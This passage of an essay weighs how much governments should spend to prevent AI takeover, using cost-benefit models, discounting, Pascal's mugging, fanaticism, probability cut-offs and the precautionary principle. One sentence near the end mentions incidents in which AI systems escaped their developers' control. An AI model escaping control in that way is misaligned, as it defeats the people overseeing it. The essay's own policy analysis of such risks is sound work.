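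According to *Thinking about the indeterminate* in Issues in Science and Technology, Posner thought people neglect such dangers because they find it hard to take an event seriously when there is no historical record of how often it happens. Cost-benefit analysis was meant to correct for this. In a talk reported by the magazine Reason, Posner put the cost of a plague that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, counting $7 million per life and $300 trillion for pain and suffering. The US government was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack. By Posner's estimate, that spending would be worthwhile if it lowered the annual probability of an attack by 1 in 500,000.

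The results depend heavily on the inputs. According to a hostile review in Mises Daily, Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, less than his figure for the plague, which would kill about a sixtieth as many people. The extinction figure works out to roughly $100,000 per person, compared with $7 million for each American. A low figure is a cautious choice for someone arguing for action, but the two values per person differ by a factor of 70.

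The probability estimate can be even less reliable. Posner's figures for one particle accelerator implied 600 expected deaths, based on a 1 in 10 million chance of killing six billion people. The Harvard Crimson asked Harvard physicists whether the calculation was right, and they all said no. Multiplying almost any probability by the world's population gives an alarming number of deaths, so the probability needs its own support.

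Costs and losses also have to be measured over the same period. Posner (2006) made this point about tsunamis in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*. Warning sirens probably cost less per year than the average annual losses they would prevent. Moving everyone away from the coast would save more lives, but in most places it would cost more than it was worth.

### The case without future generations

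Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the US government's ordinary rules justify much more spending to prevent nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. Using Toby Ord's estimates, they put the chance of one from these three sources at about 17% over a century and 1.85% over a decade. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

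They propose a set of measures that includes vaccine research, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation goes as follows:

- With fewer than nine billion people in the world, a catastrophe that killed five billion would kill at least five in nine. Each American's risk of death therefore falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
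- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 expected lives.
- At $7 million per life, the low end of the official range at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- US agencies count future benefits for less than present ones. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The measures pass the cost-benefit test. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today, and those years alone are worth $517 billion. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more realistic (a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

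The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the measures would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds like ours and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This illustrates the claim but isn't evidence for it. If the measures were a tenth as effective, the benefit would be about $65 billion, or about $160 billion with the higher value of life and the lower discount rate, and they would fail the test in both cases.

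We can also learn little about AI from the total, because only about $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs is for AI safety and governance, and most of the rest is for preventing pandemics. But a smaller reduction in risk would be enough to justify the AI spending alone. By the same cautious method, the $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by about 1 in 65,000.

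### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) started from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. If AI is at least that dangerous, similar spending might be worthwhile, though Jones doesn't claim that the spending on Covid was the right amount.

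In his model, people choose how much of their income to consume and how much to spend on lowering a single risk of extinction that arrives at the end of a period. If they spend x, the risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx),

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and α is how effective the money is. Each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. People should keep spending until the last dollar's worth of consumption they give up matters as much to them as the extra chance of survival it buys.

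In the model's baseline case, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year. This case assumes a 1% risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The baseline also assumes that a life is worth $10 million and gives no weight to future generations.

| Change from the baseline | Best annual spending (share of GDP) |
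|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% |

With a risk of 0.1%, the best amount to spend drops to zero. Jones also ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk from 0% to 2% and most of the other assumptions over wide ranges. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. These shares depend on the ranges Jones chose. The average isn't a recommendation, because a government has to pick one amount without knowing which run describes the real world.

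In an interview for Stanford's business school, Jones said the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson, 2026). He suggested at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

However, the model's percentages look too high when checked against the ordinary method. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American, using Jones's figure of $85,000 for annual GDP per person. In the baseline case, this lowers the risk of death from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The difference seems to arise because the model includes ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption in the cost. If the cost included all ten years, the best level of spending in the baseline case would be zero, and it would stay at zero until the initial risk was above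 about 2.4%.

Jones's simpler calculation doesn't have this problem. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, or $5,000 a year for 20 years, which is about 6% of GDP. But this is the value of removing the whole risk, and the calculation doesn't show how much of the risk the money would remove.

Shulman and Thornley are far more optimistic than Jones about how much spending can reduce the risk. In their analysis, $400 billion lowers it by 0.1 percentage points. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, the same amount would lower it by about 0.0045 points, or 22 times less. The comparison is rough because their spending covers three dangers and his covers one, and neither figure is based on measurements. Jones's curve may well be too pessimistic about early spending, since Shulman and Thornley put existing spending on catastrophic AI risk at under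 $100 million a year, and a field that small may still have useful, inexpensive work to do. This uncertainty about effectiveness matters much more than whether a life is valued at $7 million or $14 million.

### Counting people who don't exist yet

Extinction would kill everyone alive and also prevent all later generations from existing. If the world's population stayed at eight billion for another million years and people lived to 80, there would be 100 trillion future people. Cutting the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000 would then save 10 billion expected lives, and even a cut of one in a trillion would save 100. (Some philosophers doubt that probabilities so small should count at all.)

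Longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's long-term future, have often used this argument. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments can't base policy on it, because it would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. A government that acted on it might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents trained to rebuild civilisation, and it would lose the next election.

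Other people reject the premise that it is a great loss if future people never exist. On their view, someone who is never born isn't deprived of anything, and extinction is terrible because of the people who die. Surveys suggest opinions on this are not very settled. In one that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that life in the future would be much better than now.

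This objection is weaker when applied to a takeover that humanity survives. Future people would still exist but would have no control over their society, so someone can care about them without thinking that it is good to create more people.

Discounting also gives future generations almost no weight in official calculations. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life saved 500 years from now counts for less than a two-millionth of a life saved today. Discounting money makes sense because money can earn a return in the meantime, but it is much harder to see why a death should matter less just because it happens later.

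Shulman and Thornley suggest a compromise in which governments count whatever citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future people. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges, which would save few people now but might let humanity recover from a disaster.

They also argue that humanity would be almost as safe if governments ignored future generations when choosing what to fund, because the best measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and each further measure has less risk left to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that this leads to an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but only 0.25 if the government has already halved the other.

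### When the action may not work, or costs more than money

An action meant to lower the risk of takeover may not do so. Safety research could speed up AI development by making AI more useful, and a strict law in one country could move development to another with weaker rules. Suppose an action has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 1 in 10,000 and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is 1 in 50,000, worth about $88 billion in the example country instead of $440 billion. If the chances were even, the action would be worth nothing. This uncertainty is a good reason to fund early research into what works, since such research costs little compared with the decisions it could improve.

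Some actions work only if several parties take them together. Jones told Gilson that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company keeps racing because it thinks slowing down alone would change nothing. An agreement between all the companies could therefore achieve much more than paying one of them to be careful.

Spending can also limit the damage if prevention fails. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that societies probably spend too little on AI safety, and that planning for a joint response is especially neglected because everyone benefits from it but a few organisations have to pay. Such planning would also help with accidents and misuse, but it would do little once a takeover had happened.

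If an action delays AI, the lost benefits count against it. Safety research mostly costs money, but a pause could also lead to deaths. Suppose that advanced AI would save 100,000 lives a year in the example country through better medicine. A one-year delay would then have to cut the chance of everyone's death by 1 in 3,400 to save as many lives, on average, as it lost.

In a 2024 paper on this trade-off, Jones asked how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for economic growth of 10% a year. He found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also helped people live longer, because extra income matters less to people who are already rich, while extra years of life keep their value. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an online extension of that paper, adds the possibilities of pausing AI to work on safety and of some economic growth without AI. Growth without AI weakens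 the case for accepting a high risk, because people then give up less by waiting.

An action can pass the cost-benefit test and still be a worse use of money than the alternatives. Before discounting, Shulman and Thornley's measures cost about $2.2 million for each American life saved, which is low by the standards of US regulation. If the measures were a tenth as effective, each life would cost $22 million, and the same money would probably save more people elsewhere. Health economists also often use stricter standards than transport officials. At $100,000 for each year of healthy life, Shulman and Thornley's 0.1-point reduction is worth $412 billion, barely more than the $400 billion it costs.

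### Do warnings distract from present harms?

Attention is also limited, and critics say warnings about extinction draw it away from the harm AI already does, such as spreading misinformation and treating people unfairly. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, though it accepted that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

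Critics say that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and draws the attention of companies and politicians towards future AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out three conditions for this argument to work: these things must be happening, the warnings must be causing them, and they must reduce efforts against present harms. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than warnings about extinction do. They found no evidence that the warnings caused the growth, but that doesn't prove the warnings didn't. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about existential risk.

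Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on members of the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines and opening passages about existential risks, a second read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results, and they registered their hypotheses in advance.

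The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risks. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.28 points in the February experiment and 0.25 in the June one. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. In May, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was just short of statistical significance after correcting for multiple hypotheses. In the larger June experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. Participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

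This is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. But reading five headlines is very different from following years of news coverage. Participants also rated each harm separately, so they could rate them all highly, whereas a parliament with time for one AI bill has to choose. The experiments didn't study the legislators, research funders and regulators who make such choices, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions. Regardless of public opinion, a regulator that moves five of its ten inspectors to takeover risks has fewer left for present harms.

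Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, argue that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, and that public concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, the warnings are less likely to crowd out other concerns, but also less likely to produce the spending that Jones and others want.

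Some spending reduces both present harm and the risk of a future catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI does now can make other existential risks worse, so reducing that damage also helps long-term safety somewhat. The UK government's 2023 annex similarly described investing in reducing the risks of frontier AI now as good preparation for some future risks. But spending on an underground refuge, or on research into controlling systems that don't exist yet, does little to reduce present harm.

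## When a probability is too small to count

Multiplying a loss by its probability works well for ordinary risks such as warehouse fires. It gives strange results when the probability is tiny and the stakes have no upper limit, because a large enough payoff can then make up for any probability, however small. The longtermist argument that cutting extinction risk by even one in a trillion would be very valuable has this form, so it matters whether the whole case for preventing AI takeover has it too.

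### The St Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging

In the St Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced three centuries ago, someone flips a fair coin until it lands on heads. If this takes n flips, the player wins $2ⁿ. Each possible prize is twice as large as the one before and half as likely, so each adds $1 to the expected value:

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

By this measure the game is worth any price, yet someone who pays $1,000 to play has a 511 in 512 chance of losing money. A limit on the prize removes the problem. If the casino can pay at most $1 billion, the expected value is only about $31. But the problem returns if the prizes are units of value instead of dollars and value has no limit.

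Bostrom (2009) turned the puzzle into a story, *Pascal's mugging*, a name that Eliezer Yudkowsky had coined. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal a deal. Pascal's wallet holds 10 livres, which are worth about one happy day to him. The mugger claims to have magic powers and promises 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return for the wallet. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will deliver. He therefore expects to gain 100 happy days on average and give up about one, so he hands over his wallet.

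Nothing in the story is infinite. If Pascal had been more sceptical, the mugger could have promised more.

One response is to believe larger promises less. In the story, Pascal gives the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning ten times the money, but a much lower chance of returning 2,000 times as much. If every tenfold increase in a promise made it more than ten times less believable, larger promises would be worth less than smaller ones. This is sensible with muggers, who have a reason to exaggerate, but it doesn't work in general, because in the St Petersburg game the coin determines the probabilities, and they fall only as fast as the prizes grow.

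### Fanaticism and its alternatives

*Fanaticism* is the view that a chance, however tiny, of a large enough gain or loss can outweigh any certain one. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines it for gains as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V such that a chance ε of getting V, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting v for certain. For someone who maximises expected value, V only has to be larger than v/ε. They would therefore prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving more than 10¹⁵ lives to saving 1,000 lives for certain.

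Rejecting fanaticism has unwelcome consequences, even though the view can seem absurd, as Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. They imagine that you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 99.9% chance of working. Each ticket he offers after that gives ten times as many years as the one before and is 0.1% less likely to work.

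| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | About 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

Each trade looks excellent, and multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. But someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. There are only three ways to respond:

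- *Recklessness* is accepting that the last ticket is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas use this word for what is nearly the same thing as fanaticism.
- *Timidity* is refusing one of the trades, and continuing to refuse it however many years the devil adds, because of a tiny drop in probability.
- *Non-transitivity* is holding that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first.

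The result doesn't depend on the particular numbers or on expected value theory. If a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for a small enough drop in probability, a series of such trades can lead from a certain prize to one with any probability above zero. Anyone who accepts every trade, and also thinks that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, is reckless.

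The simplest reason for timidity is that value has a ceiling. Suppose that 10¹⁰ (ten billion) years of happy life is already very close to the best a life can be, and that you can choose between two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives you 10¹⁰ happy years and tails gives you an hour of misery. In the second, heads gives you 10⁸⁰ happy years and tails gives you an hour and one second of misery. Because extra years add almost nothing near the ceiling, the extra second of misery would be enough to make the second toss worse, which is hard to believe.

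If the value of the whole world had a ceiling, how much good anyone can do now would also depend, oddly, on how close the world already is to it, and therefore on what happened in distant galaxies or ancient Egypt. For a catastrophe such as takeover, the relevant limit is on how bad things can get. Beckstead and Thomas find such a limit even less plausible, since additional years of suffering don't seem to become less bad as they add up.

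Recklessness also has serious problems. If the prizes in the St Petersburg game are units of value, a reckless person must consider the game better than any prize it can produce. After winning, they should therefore give up any prize, however large, for another turn. They must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

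Wilkinson thinks fanaticism is more plausible than its alternatives. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 to prevent one death from malaria for certain. The donor could instead fund research, with perhaps a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of success, on an exotic kind of computer that might support infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson intuitively rejects funding the research, but he thinks people's intuitions about small probabilities deserve little trust. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

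These studies are a good reason not to dismiss a 1% risk of takeover just because it feels negligible. They provide much less support for betting a life on odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, since it could be reasonable to ignore a probability that small even if ignoring 1% is a mistake.

Wilkinson's argument about scale is more powerful. Suppose fanaticism is false, so that for some tiny probability ε, no prize is large enough for an ε chance of it to be better than saving v lives for certain. Then either an ε chance of some prize is better than a smaller certain benefit, or no prize is large enough for that either.

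If some prize does, multiplying all the stakes by the same number can change which option is better, even though the probabilities and the ratios between the outcomes stay the same. That would make sense for money, since a millionaire has less use for another $100 than a poor person does. But Wilkinson assumes that the value of an outcome is the total value of all the lives in it, so each additional life saved matters as much as the last.

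If no prize, however large, makes a tiny probability ε of winning it better than a modest benefit for certain, then somewhere between ε and certainty there are two almost equal probabilities where a trivial benefit at the higher one is at least as good as an astronomical benefit at the lower one. That seems absurdly sensitive to a small difference in probability.

The philosopher Bradley Monton argues against fanaticism because people live only once. Maximising expected value works well over a long enough series of bets, but nobody lives long enough to expect to win a bet at 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson replies that many people's decisions shape how the world goes, so unlikely bets can succeed for the group. This reply holds for independent bets, such as thousands of donors backing different medical projects. It holds less well for takeover, because there is only one humanity and all the donors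 are betting on the same event.

*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) describes a case where refusing a bet works out better in the long run. Satan offers to flip a coin every fifty years. Heads means bliss on an enormous number of planets, and tails means fifty years of torture for everyone on Earth. If the prize is large enough, accepting always has the higher expected value, but the chance that the coin will ever land on heads is less than one in a googolplex. A population that keeps accepting will almost certainly suffer for a billion years and get nothing. Kosonen concludes from paradoxes like this that we must give up some principle of rationality that seems compelling.

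### Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off

Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. Philosophers call this Nicolausian discounting, and it would let Pascal refuse to give the mugger his wallet. The difficulty is deciding what counts as very small. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen describes several proposals. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because that was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, a risk that reasonable people ignore. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 for a similar reason. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, but thinks the right cut-off can vary from person to person within reason.

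Monton's cut-off only just allows Pascal to ignore the mugger's offer. Pascal gave the mugger a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of delivering, which is a fifth of the cut-off, but he gave a 1 in a quadrillion chance that the mugger had magic powers at all, which is twice the cut-off.

The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues that people may ignore small probabilities because they can't calculate with unlimited precision. Any rule for making decisions must therefore allow a margin of error, so if people may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, they may also ignore those with a probability just above zero. Wilkinson objects that the same reasoning applies to the new rule. If people may ignore anything below ε, a margin of error allows them to ignore anything below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually everything. Smith's preferred version also lets the cut-off change with the gamble. If a gamble has finitely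 many outcomes, the cut-off falls below the probability of the least likely one, so this version doesn't rule out fanaticism.

A fixed cut-off does not stop people from taking long shots either. Someone who uses Buffon's cut-off and thinks value has no ceiling should accept the devil's first 9,205 trades, even though these leave a 99.99% chance of dying that night. The cut-off applies only from the next trade, which would lower the chance of survival below 1 in 10,000.

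Barrington (2022, *Deontological decision theory*) points out that people who exclude a possibility will not take any bet on it. A homeowner who treats a 1 in 20,000 chance of a flood as zero will not pay even a penny for flood insurance. A cut-off that protects people from Pascal's mugging can therefore also make them refuse very cheap insurance against real risks.

### Dividing a risk into pieces

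The most serious problem with cut-offs is that the size of a probability depends on how finely we describe the outcome. Suppose there are a thousand possible routes to AI takeover, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Someone using Buffon's cut-off would ignore them all. But if no two routes can occur together, the probability that one of them occurs is 1,000 × 1/100,000, or 1%, which is 100 times the cut-off.

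A risk can be divided by time in the same way. Kosonen cites Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 existential risk from unaligned AI over the next century. If the risk were spread evenly, it would be about 1 in 8 million for any particular hour, and a person who ignores risks that small could ignore it in every hour of the century. Even Buffon's example has this problem, since a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each day adds up to about 3.6% over a year, which is a good reason for a man with a family to buy life insurance.

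The natural reply is to group similar outcomes before applying the cut-off. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* defends this for outcomes on a continuous scale, where each exact result has a probability of zero but a range of results can have a substantial probability. Grouping also makes sense for takeover, because the thousand routes all end with people permanently losing power and the same safeguards may block many of them.

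A rule for grouping outcomes that works in every case is harder to find. Grouping only equally good outcomes would separate a takeover on Monday from one on Tuesday, which might be very slightly better because people would have had one more day of freedom. Pruss (2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large N. If N is a million, a player can lose at most $1 and wins about $500,000 on average, but each result has a probability of only about one in a million. Ignoring every result that unlikely would leave nothing to evaluate. We could instead limit the total probability we ignore, but we would still need to know which results to ignore.

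*Tail discounting* answers that question by ordering outcomes from worst to best and ignoring a small share of the probability at each end, except to break ties. If takeover has a 1% probability and is the worst possible outcome, someone who ignores the worst 1 in 10,000 still counts 99% of the takeover risk, however many routes lead to takeover. If outcomes worse than takeover are likely enough to make up the whole ignored share at the bottom, takeover counts in full, even if its own probability is tiny.

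Tail discounting is the best version of the proposal, but it is still very sensitive near the cut-off. Beckstead and Thomas show that, under tail discounting, saving one life with a probability just above the cut-off would be at least as good as saving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it. In *Probability discounting and money pumps*, Kosonen (2024) argues that people who discount small probabilities can also be exploited by a money pump, a series of choices that leaves them with a sure loss. In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure leads either to verdicts like those of fanaticism or to circular preferences.

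### Whether AI takeover is such a case

These disputes matter little for the probability of takeover itself, because most estimates from forecasters and researchers lie between about 0.1% and 10%, and even 0.1% is above every proposed cut-off.

| Cut-off | A 0.1% risk is larger by a factor of | A 10% risk is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon: 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Condorcet: 1 in 144,768 | 145 | 14,477 |
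| Monton: 1 in 2 quadrillion | 2 trillion | 200 trillion |

The comparison depends on the period. A 0.1% risk between 2026 and 2100 is only about 1 in 74,000 a year, which is below Buffon's cut-off. But laws and research done now could affect the risk for decades, so the relevant figure is the risk over the whole period. Someone who thinks that total risk is one in a million could still ignore it by Buffon's standard, but only if the reasoning behind the estimate is very unlikely to be wrong.

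The UK Government Office for Science said there was insufficient evidence to rule out an existential threat. By itself, that statement would be uncomfortably similar to the argument of the mugger, who also asks Pascal to admit that he might be telling the truth. But there is some evidence of how likely takeover is, including tests of what AI systems can do and incidents in which they have escaped their developers' control. This evidence is poor, but it is much better than a stranger's word. The ordinary cost-benefit case for reducing the risk also doesn't need an astronomical prize to outweigh tiny odds.

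### The chance that one action makes the difference

A catastrophe can be fairly likely even though any one person has almost no chance of preventing it. A donor considering a grant faces three possibilities: takeover happens with or without the grant, takeover is avoided with or without the grant, or the grant decides the outcome. The third can be extremely unlikely even if takeover has a 10% chance. Kosonen considers this the strongest argument for ignoring existential risk on the basis of small probabilities.

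If the effect of Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme on the risk of a global catastrophe were proportional to spending, a $100,000 grant towards it would have about a 1 in 4 billion chance of preventing one. That is far below Buffon's and Condorcet's cut-offs, but 500,000 times Monton's. The expected benefit is not negligible, because if the catastrophe would kill five billion people, the grant would save 1.25 lives on average.

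Kosonen replies that ignoring such chances can lead a group to disaster. In her example, an asteroid is heading for Earth and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of hitting it. Suppose there are 100,000 interceptors, each with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance. If all of them fire, the chance of at least one hit is more than 99%. If each operator uses Buffon's cut-off, nobody fires and the asteroid hits the Earth. The operators could avoid this by considering what they can achieve together. But by the same reasoning, people who care about existential risk should consider their combined chance of preventing a catastrophe, which may well be above the cut-off.

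EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* argues that working on causes like these is not fundamentally different from voting, which few people would call a Pascal's mugging. Suppose one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a national election, and the better result is worth $100 to each of 300 million people. The vote will almost certainly change nothing, but its expected benefit is $3,000.

Spending on AI safety is like voting in that many small contributions can together have a large effect. But we know that votes decide elections and that a vote for a candidate helps that candidate. Nobody knows whether the combined spending will prevent a takeover, and some of it could make one more likely.

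The contributions may also fail together. Suppose 1,000 grants each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing takeover. If each would succeed in different circumstances, the chance that one of them prevents it is about 1%, as with the thousand routes. But if they all depend on the same doubtful theory of how to control AI, they might all succeed or all fail, and the chance that any of them prevents takeover could be as low as 1 in 100,000. Grouping them would then not raise the chance above Buffon's cut-off. Funding several unrelated approaches makes the comparison with the asteroid more accurate and is a sensible precaution for anyone who doesn't know which approach will work.

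Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people would want to maximise expected value consistently over a large series of decisions. This supports small donations to many different causes better than it supports one large bet. A donor who spends a career funding hundreds of unrelated projects can reasonably expect some to succeed. If the projects instead all concern AI takeover, their results are much more correlated, and the donor may never learn whether any made a difference.

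Without some limit, this reasoning can justify almost anything. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks someone in a pub for a pint. His argument relies on plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action could affect it. A donor whose grant is worthwhile only because it might benefit trillions of future people is in a similar position to the person he asks. A government choosing a national safety programme usually isn't, because it can compare the programme's whole effect with its whole cost. But a very strict cut-off could still rule out such a programme. Buffon's rule would treat a 1 in 65,000 reduction in risk as nothing, although Shulman and Thornley's cautious method would justify spending $10 billion on AI safety to achieve it.

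## Precaution when the odds are unknown

Cost-benefit analysis requires a probability, and so does any rule for ignoring very small probabilities. Forecasters have put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century as low as 0.12% and as high as 20%, and it isn't obvious that a government should pick a number in between and act on it. The precautionary principle is meant for situations like this. It is a family of rules that call for protection against serious harm before anyone has shown the harm is likely.

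### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Economists and philosophers distinguish three situations, partly following the work of Frank Knight in 1921, which Peterson (2006) cites:

- *Risk:* we know the possible outcomes and can give each a probability, as with a roulette wheel.
- *Uncertainty:* we know the possible outcomes, but have no probabilities for them or only vague ones.
- *Ignorance:* we don't even know all the possible outcomes.

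AI takeover is mainly a case of uncertainty, because people can describe the outcome but disagree enormously about its probability. It also involves some ignorance, because there may be routes to takeover that nobody has thought of. Still, hardly anyone who has studied the question would put the probability at one in a trillion or at 99.99%, so a rule that assumes we know nothing about the odds would ignore some of what we do know.

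### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference on the environment. Under the declaration, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out one reason for delay but doesn't require anyone to act.

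The 1998 Wingspread statement, by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, is stronger. It calls for precautions even if some cause-and-effect relationships are not fully established, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. Buchak's *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019) describes the strong form as requiring serious measures to prevent any serious harm we cannot rule out. The UK Government Office for Science used similar words about AI in 2023, but did not conclude that such measures were required.

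Critics say that the weak form of the precautionary principle is trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and that the strong form is incoherent, because it can forbid the precautions it calls for. Steel explains both objections in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*.

The weak form may be less trivial than it sounds, because governments have often waited too long. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, where people disregarded the danger to the lungs until there was proof. Steel also examined supposed cases of excessive precaution and found that governments had often not regulated at all, or had taken mild, easily reversed steps, such as requiring a warning label on products containing saccharin. This history is a reason to expect too little precaution in general, but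 restricting AI could cost far more than requiring a warning label.

### Choosing by the worst case

*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It requires a ranking of the outcomes but no probabilities. Suppose a government has to decide whether to restrict a new technology, and scores the outcomes like this:

| | The technology is safe | The technology is dangerous | Worst outcome |
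|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict it | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Don't restrict it | 100 | −950 | −950 |

Under maximin, the government should restrict the technology because the worst outcome is 50 with restriction and −950 without it. This holds even if the chance of danger is one in a billion, or if the unrestricted technology would be worth a million points when safe. With the original payoffs, someone who maximises expected value would restrict it only if the chance of danger were above about 3.8%.

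A related rule, *minimax regret*, accounts for the benefits lost by taking a precaution. Regret is the difference between the outcome you get and the best one you could have had in the same circumstances. Restricting a safe technology has a regret of 40, and leaving a dangerous one unrestricted has a regret of 1,000, so this rule also favours restriction. But if the unrestricted technology were worth 10,000 when safe, restricting it would have a regret of 9,940, and the rule would favour leaving it unrestricted.

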